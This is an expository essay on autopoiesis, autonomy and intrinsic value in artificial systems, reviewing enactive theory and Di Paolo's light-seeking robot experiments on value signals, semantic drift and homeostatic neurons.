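# Values and self-determination in artificial systems that are not fully autopoietic

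## Autopoiesis, autonomy and what makes a value a system's own

An autopoietic system, such as a living cell, continually produces its own parts and boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term in the early 1970s to describe the minimal organization of living things. The idea has since become a foundation of enactive cognitive science, which explains the mind through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Enactive theorists hold that purposes also come from self-production. A cell can fail to keep itself going, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of any outside judgment. Robots, simulated agents and language models do not produce themselves. Whether one of them could still have values of its own depends on which features of the cell matter, and on whether those features can occur without the cell's chemistry.

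In a critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas used the example of a target-seeking torpedo. Its sensors detect the target, its steering responds, and the response changes what the sensors detect next. An observer can properly call this behaviour goal-directed, but Jonas thought the torpedo was not the kind of whole that could be the bearer of the purpose, because it exists whether its mechanism is running or idle. A living thing, he wrote, is different: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) applied this contrast to the robotics of their day. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, so its existence does not depend on anything it does.

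Jonas called the organism's condition "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, because atoms pass through it while its form persists, but it still needs matter, because the form lasts only as long as the flow does. When the flow stops and the form merely coincides with the material present, the organism is dead. A robot has neither the freedom nor the need, since its identity is its present arrangement of parts.

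Philosophers speak of intrinsic teleology when a purpose belongs to the system itself rather than being ascribed by an observer or fixed by a designer. A thermostat's target temperature, for example, comes from whoever made or set the thermostat. Jonas went further and held that an organism is concerned about its own existence. This is the weakest step in the argument. He based it on our own experience of being alive, and Froese and Ziemke concede that a precarious metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful point of view. They ask readers to judge the claim by how well the resulting theory hangs together. Some critics doubt that even cells have purposes. A more modest claim is that an organism's organization determines what counts as success and failure for it. We can test whether this is also true of artificial systems without deciding whether any of them feels anything.

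### From the cell to autonomy in general

Through the 1990s, Varela defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes producing components that continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where they exist. In a cell, the metabolic network builds both itself and the membrane, and the membrane keeps the network from diffusing into the surrounding fluid, so neither lasts long without the other.

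During the 1970s people began to apply the word "autopoiesis" more broadly, even to social institutions. Varela complained that such uses "confuse autopoiesis with autonomy", and in his 1979 book he separated the two, restricting autopoiesis to molecular systems. For autonomy in general he required what he called organizational closure, which means that a system's processes depend recursively on one another for their generation and realization, and together form a unit recognizable in whatever domain they occupy. This definition requires neither the production of molecules nor a physical boundary, so Varela could count the immune system, the nervous system and other systems as autonomous.

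This step matters because an older line of thought equated autopoiesis with life and life with cognition, which by definition ruled out cognition in a machine without a metabolism. Since 1979, one can ask whether a different kind of network, such as one made of recurring patterns of perception and action (sensorimotor autonomy), is closed in the required sense. One can investigate this by studying how the network works.

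Later writers mostly say "operational closure", more or less interchangeably with Varela's term. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, give a test for it: the conditions that enable any process in the system must include other processes of the same system. A closed system can still take in material from outside, as a cell takes in sugar. Di Paolo and colleagues add that the network must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down or fall apart if the rest of the network stopped supporting them. Without precariousness, processes could support one another without needing that support to exist. A network that is both closed and precarious generates and sustains an identity. Froese and Ziemke call this constitutive autonomy, of which autopoiesis is the molecular form.

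Organizational closure requires a system's parts to produce and maintain one another, not just regulate one another through feedback. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion between the two to the cyberneticians of the 1940s, who took the concept of feedback from the analysis of the centrifugal governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed, and then treated all circular causation as feedback. A governor and its engine regulate each other, but neither makes or maintains the other. Likewise, a torpedo's feedback loop runs through sensors and rudders made in a factory. Rubin and colleagues also defend a stronger thesis, that no algorithmic description can fully capture organizational closure. They present this as an interpretation, and the distinction between feedback and closure does not depend on it.

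A candle flame is a harder case, because it is precarious and does, up to a point, maintain itself. If a small puff of air disturbs it, its temperature recovers and the upward flow of air resumes. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) still deny that a flame is autonomous, because it only reacts to disturbances and never acts selectively on them. They contrast it with a cell that avoids bursting under osmotic pressure by pumping ions out through its membrane. Pumping ions against a gradient takes work, and the cell can do it only because it already contains a suitable chain of reactions. Moreno and colleagues distinguish constitutive processes, which produce the system's identity, from interactive processes, which control its dealings with the environment, and they require both for autonomy. Froese and Ziemke treat the active,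 interactive part as a separate requirement, so their pair of terms does not match this one exactly. On either account, lasting for a while under disturbance is not enough for autonomy.

This differs from what engineers usually mean by an autonomous robot, which is one that runs without an operator. The Greek roots of "autonomy" mean "self-law", and enactive theorists take them nearly literally. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, a system whose identity a designer has fully specified, and which cannot regenerate its own constitution, can only follow the laws in its design, however plastic or lifelike its behaviour. It may learn, but at some level it will meet a limit on its function that somebody else imposed. A cell has limits too, but they result partly from its own activity. In this sense, a system is self-determining when it helps set the norms and limits it acts under, which a machine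 may not do even if it is entirely free of outside control.

### Why self-production alone gives no better or worse

Varela located the source of meaning in breakdowns of autopoiesis. Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this account in a 2005 paper. Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, so a well-fed bacterium and one close to starvation are equally autopoietic. If self-production is the only source of norms, then any event the system survives is as good as any other, and an event that destroys the system cannot be bad for it either, because nothing remains for the event to be bad for. Self-production alone therefore cannot explain why a bacterium should prefer more sugar to less.

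Di Paolo's repair starts from robustness and adds adaptivity. Any autopoietic system can withstand some range of disturbances and internal changes. The states it can survive make up its viability set, which is bounded and may change over time. A system can stay inside this set passively, because it is sturdy or its surroundings are benign. When the state of an adaptive system comes close enough to the boundary, the system distinguishes the tendencies that carry it towards the boundary from those that carry it away, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones. In dynamical terms, it prevents its state from reaching the boundary with an outward velocity.

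Froese and Ziemke argue that adaptivity does not require an inner observer who compares the system with an independently given world. The system need only monitor its own effort, and a disturbance that demands more regulation is, by that measure, more serious. Adaptivity also differs from adaptedness, the good fit between a species and its habitat that natural selection produces, because a well-adapted creature may still have no means of telling that it is in trouble.

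Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements from these materials. The first is that constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic teleology. By itself, constitutive autonomy yields only a uniform norm, under which anything that does not kill the system is equally fine. The second is that adaptivity is necessary for sense-making, in which the system evaluates its encounters by what they mean for the continuation of its identity. Adaptivity adds degrees of better and worse to the norm. Sense-making also requires constitutive autonomy, because this evaluation has to refer to an identity that the system itself maintains. Froese and Ziemke claim that the two conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient for intentional agency, and they expect the list to grow.

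Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI, and they argue against building adaptivity first and leaving autonomy for later. A definition of cognition proposed by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart would allow that order. It counts a system as cognitive if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint, a limit within which the system has to stay. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot on a table top that must keep moving without falling off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add a second rule, that the robot must also keep to one half of the table. Under the definition, the robot would then be cognitive on that half and stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although the crossing makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the experimenter who made the rule.

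The objection works against arbitrary rules, but the edge of the table is less arbitrary than the line down the middle, since a fall might wreck the robot. Still, the controller that keeps the robot within either limit does not depend on that steering for its existence in the way a cell's metabolism depends on pumping ions. One could imagine a machine whose controller did. The limit would then follow from how the machine keeps itself going, even though someone had designed and built it. Who built a system is therefore a separate question from who set its standard, though the two are easy to confuse when every system under consideration has a builder.

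### Values with and without a metabolism

Di Paolo and colleagues define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity. This definition does not mention life, but the best-understood process of this kind is autopoiesis, and the value that goes with it is metabolic. Food is good and poison bad for an organism because of how they affect its continued self-production.

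Di Paolo and colleagues contrast this view with a familiar alternative, in which evolution has built values into the organism as fixed standards, so that some structure in the body carries the information that food is good. Suppose a mutation altered the structure so that it marked poison as good, and the animal sought out poison and died. It seems odd to say that poison had become a positive value for this animal. For poison really to be good, the mutation would have to reorganize the animal so that it thrived on the poison, which would then be food. Di Paolo and colleagues also describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until the patient's metabolism depends on it. Withdrawal would then be fatal, even though the drug itself would kill most people. The drug's value has reversed because the whole system has changed. They do not deny that members of a species share norms, or that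 particular structures help an animal appraise its situation. But they argue that an internal signal can be wrong about what is good for the system that carries it, so the signal has to be judged by a standard outside itself.

If the definition does not mention metabolism, other processes might meet it, and their values would be non-metabolic. Di Paolo and colleagues see two logical possibilities, each with its own difficulty.

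A process might generate value alongside autopoiesis, living off an organism much as a parasite does. Di Paolo and colleagues give smoking as an everyday example. Metabolism can explain the mechanism of addiction, but smoking is not about survival in the way that breathing is. The difficulty is to explain how one creature's different values relate and what happens when they conflict. If a person takes an overdose of sleeping pills in order to die, their body will fight to stay alive. In an autoimmune disease, the body attacks itself, to the person's dismay. Andreas Weber, who with Varela first derived intrinsic teleology from autopoiesis, seems to hold that all value ultimately comes down to metabolic value. Di Paolo and colleagues reject this for creatures in which several levels of value can clash. They also remark that Varela's description of the organism as a "meshwork of selfless selves"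 avoids the question of how the selves make up one subject.

The other possibility is a process that generates value without an underlying living organism, and most artificial candidates would have to fall into this category. Di Paolo and colleagues ask where the teleology could come from in such a case, and for whom or for what the value would be a value. On a strict reading of the definition, it would be a value for the process whose viability is in question. Whether that is enough depends on whether one thinks a value needs a subject beyond the process. Di Paolo and colleagues leave this open and list the possibility of genuine values without autopoiesis among the big mysteries.

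### What makes a system an agent

A system might have something at stake and still do nothing about it, so an account of value does not by itself explain agency. In their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, a definition that Jonas's torpedo easily meets. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), object that such definitions rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining just as much as "agent" does. They propose three conditions instead: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

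Individuality means that a system sets its own boundary with its environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a robot are mechanically connected, but its designer or user still decides what counts as part of the robot. If every identity needed an observer to confer it, the observer's own identity would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore distinguish themselves from their environment, and organisms appear to do so through the same activity that keeps them alive.

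Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. An agent acts on its surroundings and is not merely acted on by them, but physics offers no simple way to tell the difference. One proposal is that the agent is whichever party supplies the energy for the action. A cell that pumps ions passes this test, but a gliding bird fails it because the wind supplies nearly all the force, even though the bird directs its flight with slight movements of its wings. Another proposal is that the agent is the party whose changes come first and statistically predict changes in the other. However, the usual measures typically assume stationary data and only weak nonlinearity, and an animal's interactions with its environment may well meet neither assumption. The asymmetry that agency requires is that the agent, and not only its surroundings, regulates how the two are coupled. The gliding bird meets this condition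 because it changes how the wind acts on it.

Normativity requires that the agent regulate this activity according to certain norms, by which it can do well or badly. A planet, by contrast, cannot make a mistake in its orbit. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as having their own form of causation, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

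Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions to define an agent as an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with the environment and thereby contributes to sustaining itself. They treat protocells, very simple precursors of living cells, as a paradigm case, but say explicitly that the definition is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that none of the three conditions refers to being alive, and draws on them to argue for autonomous agency in systems made up of people and machines. The definition therefore admits non-living agents in principle. Whether any artificial system meets it is a further question, and the requirement that the system sustain itself through its own regulation is hard to meet.

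### Models and instances

Much of the work on artificial autonomy consists of simulations, so one has to ask in each case whether the result is a model of autonomy or an instance of it. A program can calculate how a membrane thins as metabolism slows, but the computer running it loses nothing when the simulated cell dies. Froese and Ziemke hold that a model is meant to help explain a phenomenon and need not instantiate it. Moreno and colleagues agree that the study of life needs models of autonomy and does not have to aim at producing the real thing, but they add that if people did produce a truly autonomous system, we might call it alive, and its artificial origin would become secondary. They judged that nobody had yet produced one. Rubin and colleagues, writing in August 2026 with language models in mind, similarly hold that one can simulate living things in particular respects without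 thereby realizing organizational closure. The dispute over where a model ends and an instance begins is sharpest for simulated cells. In other cases, it is enough to remember that an excellent model can teach us a great deal about values without having any.

Four questions therefore apply to any artificial candidate:

1. What sustains itself? The answer should name a process and the other processes that hold it up, and the physical device is often the wrong thing to name.
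2. What is at stake for it? Something must be able to run down or break up, and what the system does must make a difference to whether that happens.
3. Who set the standard? A limit may follow from the way the process keeps itself going, or a designer may have written it in, perhaps by way of a fitness function or a reward.
4. Is this a model of autonomy or an instance of it?

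## Two light-seeking robots: a built-in value signal and self-regulating neurons

Driving towards a light is about the simplest task used to test ideas about value. A simulated robot on a flat plane has to find a lamp that appears somewhere, a behaviour biologists call phototaxis. An observer can easily tell whether the robot succeeds, but it is harder to say whether success matters to the robot. Ezequiel Di Paolo worked on two experiments that bear on this question, with similar robots and the same task. One robot has a built-in signal that tracks how well it is doing, while the other has no such signal but has neurons that change their connections whenever they fire too strongly or too weakly.

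Both robots come from evolutionary robotics. The experimenter writes a formula, the fitness function, that scores a robot's behaviour. A program then keeps the best-scoring controllers from a population, copies them with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Di Paolo and colleagues favour this method because the experimenter decides what counts as success but leaves the mechanism to the evolutionary search, which can find mechanisms nobody would have thought of. A person therefore set the original standard of success in both experiments, but the experiments differ in what happens to that standard once the robot's controller starts to change.

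### Value systems

Many theories of learning give an animal or a robot a separate part that evaluates its performance. One of the best known is the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, which treats brain development as a kind of natural selection among connections. In this theory, neural structures called value systems provide the criterion for selection. A value system for reaching, for instance, becomes active when the hand comes close to its target, and this activity strengthens the connections that took part in the movement. The brain therefore needs no ready-made programme for reaching, and it can cope with differences in anatomy between bodies. But according to the theory, evolution fixed the value system itself before birth, and it does not learn from its own evaluations.

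Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier applied the idea to robotics in their book *Understanding Intelligence*. They argued that an autonomous agent needs a way to judge what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, call such designs value system architectures. One part of the controller generates behaviour, and a separate part evaluates that behaviour and directs learning. The first part has access to value only through the signal it receives.

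Critics doubted this arrangement before anyone ran the experiment. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine". She thought flexible behaviour required a more general kind of value than a module could provide. Pfeifer and Scheier themselves acknowledged that a very specific value system leaves little room for new behaviour, while a very general one hardly constrains behaviour at all.

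Learning does not require a separate evaluator either. Yamauchi and Beer, and later Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, evolved networks with fixed connections that could both behave and learn. Froese and Ziemke describe another example by Izquierdo and Harvey, whose simulated robot had to find food that lay either up or down a temperature gradient. The robot learned which direction led to food, used this to forage better on later trials, and changed the association when conditions changed. Its network's connections stayed fixed, but the activity of one slowly changing neuron seemed to reflect which kind of environment the robot was in. These results show only that a separate value system is unnecessary in some cases, and animals might still have one.

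### A signal that depends on how the robot moves

Rohde and Di Paolo evolved a round robot, four units across, with two wheels and two light sensors. The sensors pointed 60 degrees to either side of the robot's heading, and each covered a half-circle. They were either on or off, so a single reading could not show how far away the light was. In each trial, the robot faced a sequence of four to six lights at random angles and at distances of 40 to 120 units. The controller was a small network of model neurons. In addition to the neurons that drove the wheels, it had an output neuron whose activity had to match, from moment to moment, how close the robot had come to the current light.

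The fitness function combined the two demands:

F = S × J + 0.001 × S

Here S scores the robot's light-seeking and J scores the accuracy of the signal. Because the main term is a product, a robot had to do both to score well. The small extra term helped light-seeking get started, since the search had trouble finding both abilities at once. J required the signal to follow the robot's closeness to the light better than a constant set at the average for the trial. It also required the signal's slope to follow changes in closeness better than a guess of no change.

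Rohde and Di Paolo then analysed one evolved robot in detail. They chose it because it was simple and because it used the most common strategy. Its network had no hidden neurons, no feedback connections and hardly any memory. The signal came from just three neurons, one for each sensor and the output neuron itself. With two on/off sensors, the robot could be in four situations:

| Light reaches | How the robot moves | Value signal |
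|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 |
| Right sensor only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
| Both sensors | Almost straight, drifting slightly right | About 0.5 |
| Left sensor only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

The signal tracked the robot's closeness to the light with surprising accuracy, even though it is high for light on the left and low for light on the right, and neither has any obvious connection with being close. It did so because of how the robot moves. When a new light appears, the robot turns right until its left sensor detects the light. It then drives towards the light in nearly straight stretches. Because it drifts to the right, the light keeps leaving the right sensor's range, and each time a short left turn brings it back. When the robot arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise with only the left sensor on.

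While the robot keeps to this routine, a dark left sensor means it has not yet found the light and is probably far away. Light on both sensors means it is on its way. Light on the left sensor alone usually means it has arrived. The straight stretches become shorter as the robot approaches, so the signal spends less time at 0.5 and its average rises gradually, even though the signal has only three levels.

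In one trial, the light jumped to a new position that happened to be on the robot's left, so the robot began its approach immediately. The signal stayed fairly high while the experimenters' measure of closeness dropped to zero. Rohde and Di Paolo preferred to treat the signal as the better measure of performance, rather than as an error, because the robot was well placed to reach the light soon. They had trouble with such mismatches throughout. Even after they had refined the fitness function many times, automatic selection sometimes replaced a solution they thought good with a cruder one.

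### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo next used the value signal to guide learning. They replaced the original fitness function with the output of the signal, kept the three-neuron circuit fixed, and let only the three connections from the sensors to the motors change. An evolutionary search again produced the changes, but this time it represented the selection among connections that, in Edelman's theory, happens within a single lifetime. The robot was already good at seeking light, so if the signal measured success, learning should have maintained or improved its performance.

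Instead, the robot's light-seeking quickly deteriorated after only slight changes to the connections, and by generation 50 the robot was avoiding the light in a wide circle. This happened because the left sensor alone is on whenever the light lies between 30 and 150 degrees to the left of the robot's heading, at any distance. A robot that circles with the light far off to its left therefore produces the same high signal as one that circles right beside it. The signal had correlated with closeness to the light only because the original robot rarely had the light on its left sensor alone until it arrived, and that correlation disappeared once the robot moved differently.

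Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift. The signal causes a change in behaviour, the new behaviour changes what the signal corresponds to, and the altered signal then favours yet another behaviour. Nothing inside the robot could detect the drift, because its only standard was the signal, which was high.

Another experiment by Rohde and Di Paolo helps explain why the decline was so fast. Robots that had evolved both to seek light and to estimate their performance were worse at seeking light than robots that had evolved only to seek it. Suspecting a trade-off, Rohde and Di Paolo took good light-seekers and evolved the signal on top of their existing behaviour. In some runs they kept the way the robot moved fixed, and in others they let it go on evolving. The robots with fixed movement did better on average at both tasks. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because a robot whose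 movement could evolve might adopt movements that made estimation easier. But accurate estimation was so sensitive to small variations in behaviour that good solutions kept breaking down when behaviour could vary. A signal like this is badly suited to guiding learning, because learning has to vary the behaviour.

The experiments also bear on how neuroscientists identify value systems in brains. Some groups of cells in the brain stem and limbic system become active at important events and alter connections in the cortex, which supporters of Edelman's theory take as evidence that these cells form value systems. But activity that tracks success may have a different function or none. When Rohde and Di Paolo let the signal neuron send connections to other neurons, some of the resulting robots could not seek light properly without it. In these robots, the neuron passed on an inverted copy of the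 right sensor's activity, which helped the robot turn left when the light moved out of that sensor's range. It did not judge how well the robot was doing. An experimenter who recorded from this neuron would have found that its activity correlated strongly with success and could easily have mistaken it for a value signal.

Rohde and Di Paolo evolved a signal that played no part in learning and then used it to direct learning. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that the deterioration is hardly surprising given how the signal works. A defender of value systems could reply that real evolution would favour signals that stay accurate during the learning they direct. For example, a robot with a brightness sensor could have a signal that rose as it got closer to the light, however it moved. The experiment does not rule out such signals, and Rohde and Di Paolo accept that value systems can work in robots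 whose design is rigid enough to keep the signal's meaning fixed. But the experiment shows that a signal can track success closely and still be a terrible guide to learning. Anyone who proposes a value system therefore has to explain what keeps the signal's meaning stable while the rest of the system changes.

This is a serious demand in a living body, whose material is constantly replaced as the body grows and ages. Rohde and Di Paolo think it leads to a dilemma. If a value system takes part in the loop of perception and action, learning will shift its meaning. If it is sealed off from the loop, it can apply only criteria fixed in advance, and the animal cannot acquire new values in situations its ancestors never met. They conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. This seems too strong, since a brightness sensor is part of the robot's body and its signal need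 not drift. But the sensor avoids drift only because brightness reliably indicates closeness to a lamp, which the designer has to know beforehand. The sensor would give the robot a stable value signal but no way to acquire a value that nobody had foreseen.

### Built-in values and the robot that fails without harm

The robot resembles the mutant animal described earlier, whose inherited signal marks poison as good. After semantic drift, the robot's value signal is high while the robot is failing at its task. Di Paolo and colleagues use both cases to argue against built-in values. They argue that if one structure alone generated an organism's values, the rest of the organism would be indifferent to value. They compare this view to locating a car's speed in its gas pedal. The pedal affects the speed, but speed is a property of the car as it moves along the road.

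The poison kills the animal, however, so the animal's signal is wrong by a standard that comes from its own organization. The robot is not harmed by circling far from the lamp, so its signal is wrong only by the experimenters' original standard, which they had removed from the experiment by then. The robot therefore supports the claim that a component cannot settle by itself what counts as success for the whole system, but not the further claim that value comes from the organization of the whole, because light does nothing to maintain this robot's organization. The same would be true of a robot with inputs that its designer had labelled hunger and thirst. To find out whether those inputs represented needs, one would have to check what happened to the robot if it never responded to them.

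Di Paolo and colleagues also cite research on people who had lost their sight. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues relayed images from a head-mounted camera to an array of stimulators on the skin, and these people learned to perceive visually through touch. It is hard to see how an inherited mechanism could have assigned visual meanings to a tickling on the skin, so this is good evidence that the meaning of a sensory signal can change within a lifetime. It is weaker evidence about values, because a supporter of built-in values could say that these people still wanted the same things, such as to avoid obstacles, and had merely found a new way to perceive them.

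### Neurons that rewire themselves

Several years earlier, Di Paolo had built a light-seeking robot without a value signal, described in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). He took the basic idea from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who considered an animal's behaviour adaptive if it kept certain essential variables within limits. When one of these variables crosses its limit, a second mechanism starts to change how the animal is organized, and it stops only when the variable is back within bounds. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. The mechanism doesn't need information about what has gone wrong or how to fix it, because it can make random changes until one works.

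In Di Paolo's robot, the essential variables are the firing rates of the neurons. Each neuron has a range in which it should fire. While its firing rate stays in this range, its incoming connections don't change. When it fires too much or too little, an inherited rule changes the strength of those connections. The robots evolved to approach a series of lights and to keep their neurons within range on average. They had normal vision throughout evolution.

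Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), followed Di Paolo's method as closely as they could and give the rules in full. In the simplest rule, the change in a connection is

Δw = δ × η × p × a × b

where a and b are the outputs of the two neurons that it links, η is an evolved rate of change and δ keeps the connection's strength within bounds. The important term is p, which depends on the activity of the receiving neuron. It is zero while that neuron is within its range, so nothing changes. Outside the range, p becomes positive or negative and the connection starts to shift. Two of the other rules compare the activity of one of the neurons with a threshold, and under another the connection never changes. Evolution selected a rule for each connection. None of the rules contains a term for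 light, distance or success.

After his robots had evolved, Di Paolo swapped their left and right sensors, which made them steer away from light instead of towards it. In most cases, the unfamiliar pattern of stimulation also pushed neurons out of their range, so their connections began to change. The robots went on behaving badly for a long time. According to Froese and Ziemke, some but not all of them eventually recovered. The changes brought their neurons back into range, the connections settled, and the robots approached lights again with their sensors still swapped. Robots also eventually adapted when Di Paolo radically changed the strength of the sensors or the motors. They had met none of these disruptions during evolution, so evolution could not have provided a specific remedy for any of them.

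A rule that refers only to firing rates can restore light-seeking because evolution had selected robots whose neurons stayed within range while they approached lights. In many of these robots, the neurons had become stable under the stimulation that came with a successful approach. When the sensors were reversed, the connections kept changing until they reached a stable arrangement, often one in which the robot approached the light.

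The controller changes in both robots, but with different results. In Rohde and Di Paolo's robot, a fixed value signal drove the changes, and the robot lost its ability to find lights. In Di Paolo's robot, the changes began when neural activity became unstable, and the robot regained that ability. No component of this robot has to keep a fixed meaning. Activity in the left sensor, for example, can contribute to a right turn at one time and a left turn at another. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the stable neural activity as a minimal case of a self-sustained identity. They conclude that light has a positive value for this robot, and that this value emerges from the robot's interaction with its environment rather than being built into the rules for changing the controller. They present the experiment as a first step towards a model of sense-making.

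### Changing preferences and self-instruction

The swapped sensors create a problem for a robot that already has a goal. A more demanding kind of autonomy would include changing the goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, point out that robotics has mostly studied ongoing coping, where an agent pursues a definite task and ignores distractions. A smaller body of work studies what happens when coping breaks down and the agent has to adapt, as Di Paolo's robot does. But ordinary life also includes periods when one task has ended and another hasn't begun. They describe someone who puts down a page, looks aimlessly around the desk, hears a car horn, glances out of the window, and notices that the garden needs work. The horn would have been a distraction while the person was reading, but now it leads to a new goal.

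Di Paolo and Iizuka hypothesize that the dynamics of coping involve a few coordinated variables and are hard to disturb, while those of openness involve many loosely related variables and are unstable. If they are right, an agent that sets its own goals must be able to move between stability and instability. Most robots, however, are evolved to perform only one task robustly.

Di Paolo and Iizuka modelled an agent that could instruct itself, using a component that issues instructions to the rest of its controller, to show how fragile this approach to autonomy is. In their view, autonomy is a property of how a system is organized, and the approach mistakenly treats it as a function the system performs. They object equally to theories in which the environment determines behaviour and to theories in which an internal module standing for an instinct or a drive determines it. A self-instruction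 component moves the source of the instructions inside the robot, but the rest of the robot still just follows them. We would then have to ask what determines the component's instructions. If the designer or the evolutionary search does, the robot has no more control over its goals than before. Much the same question applies to a value system's criteria.

Iizuka and Di Paolo's model of behavioural preference has no such component. It uses the same kind of homeostatic neurons as the light-seeking robot, and Di Paolo and Iizuka explain how its parts constrain one another. What the robot does affects the activity of its neurons. If that activity becomes unstable, the neurons change their connections, which alters what the robot tends to do next. The robot's preferences therefore depend on its history, and no part of the network stores them as instructions. This is a better model of preference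 than a self-instruction unit because a preference can both influence behaviour and change as a result of it.

Nevertheless, Di Paolo and Iizuka say that neither model comes close to strong autonomy. They allow that an artificial system could be autonomous without being fully autopoietic, but its designer would have to create conditions under which an identity could form and maintain itself, instead of specifying the identity directly. The preference model still has neurons, firing ranges and rules of change that exist whatever the robot does.

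### Who set the firing range?

The main objection to the self-regulating robots is that these firing ranges are set from outside the robot. Froese and Ziemke point this out and conclude that the link between internal stability and good behaviour is largely arbitrary. A controller could evolve whose neurons return to their range while the robot keeps driving away from every lamp. The connections would then stop changing, and the robot would continue to do what an observer would call failing.

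This possibility matters for the claim that light has a positive value for the robot. The robot regulates only its neurons' firing, and by that standard nothing would be wrong with driving away from the lamps. We would call it a failure because we wanted a light-seeking robot. Light does not sustain the robot's neurons the way sugar sustains a bacterium's metabolism. It affects their firing through the sensors. Evolution made that firing moderate when the robot approached lamps, but another evolutionary run could have made it moderate when the robot avoided them.

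Animals can have the same problem. Real neurons also adjust their connections to keep their activity moderate, but Stolting and Beer (2025) note in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties* that the circuits behind behaviour must often meet stricter requirements. An animal's neurons could therefore all fire at reasonable rates while their circuit failed to do its job. But an animal that keeps failing to find food will die, and its neurons with it. So its behaviour has a standard to meet besides moderate firing rates, whether or not its neurons can detect a failure in time.

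One response is to tighten the link between stability and behaviour. Froese and Ziemke say that later work partly achieved this, though they believe nobody can fully resolve the problem in robots of this type. In one experiment, Santos and colleagues swapped the robot's sensors every 250 seconds over a lifetime of 15,000 seconds. With normal vision, the robot had to seek light and keep its three neurons stable throughout. With swapped sensors, the fitness function favoured robots that were unstable and failed to find the light in the first half of their lives, then became stable and found it in the second half. Unlike Di Paolo's robots, these had evolved specifically to adapt to the swap.

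The best robot met the requirements of the fitness function. Over 10,000 runs, its score for light-seeking with swapped sensors started near zero and rose steadily during the first 10,000 seconds, and its stability improved mainly in the second half of that period. After adapting, it could seek light with its sensors in either arrangement and no longer had to become unstable to switch between the two. Its internal dynamics under normal vision had also changed, although its behaviour had not. Selection can therefore make internal stability and light-seeking rise together quite reliably. But the experimenters had written this connection into the fitness function, so the tighter link makes the robot's adaptation more dependable but doesn't make the standard any more its own.

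Randall Beer offers a different defence, which Froese and Ziemke describe. He argues that we can study an animal's behaviour without modelling its metabolism, as long as we are open about what we have left out. An animal's normal behaviour occupies a small and highly structured part of everything that could happen to it, so we can describe how the behaviour unfolds without including every detail of its body. We also study behaviour only while the animal is alive, so we can take its self-production for granted. Beer represents death as an abstract viability constraint. If the agent's actions violate this constraint, its behaviour ends and the model stops.

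This is a sound justification for a great deal of research, but it justifies the robots only as models. It is reasonable to take self-production for granted in an animal that has it, but doing so does not make a robot self-producing. The firing range also differs from Beer's limit, because a neuron that leaves its range keeps working and the robot's history continues. Ashby distinguished variables that are lethal in themselves, such as the level of oxygen in the blood, from variables that only warn of danger, such as heat on the skin. The firing range behaves like a warning, since crossing it starts a correction. But heat on the skin matters because a burn may follow, whereas if the robot's neurons never returned to their range, their connections would only keep changing.

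Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argue that adaptive regulation can identify and counter harmful tendencies only if its dynamics are partly separate from the processes it regulates, because a mechanism whose activity rose and fell exactly with metabolism could not respond to metabolic problems. An organism therefore needs a dedicated regulatory mechanism that does not take part directly in producing the organism. On this view, a robot that regulates itself without a metabolism lacks something essential to living things, but it does not misrepresent how their regulation works.

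Unlike a built-in value system, the dedicated mechanism that Barandiaran and Moreno describe is not meant to determine what is good for the organism. If it responds wrongly to a danger, the organism will be worse off whatever the mechanism registers. The nervous system is also only partly separate from metabolism. It does not follow every metabolic fluctuation, but it needs metabolism to exist, and its activity helps the animal obtain what metabolism requires. In Di Paolo's robot, the rules of change are separate from self-production only because the robot has no self-production. Froese and Ziemke therefore use the decoupling argument to defend studying regulation by itself, but they still count these robots among the systems whose existence does not depend on what they do.

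## Habits that sustain themselves

A habit lasts only while something keeps performing it, whereas the neurons of Di Paolo's light-seeking robot go on existing whatever the robot does. In a 2003 paper on robots inspired by organisms, Di Paolo suggested that engineers could give a robot the means to develop "a way of life", by which he meant habits, without trying to make it alive. Such a robot would not have to produce its own body. A pattern of behaviour would sustain itself, and any values would come from what that pattern requires to continue.

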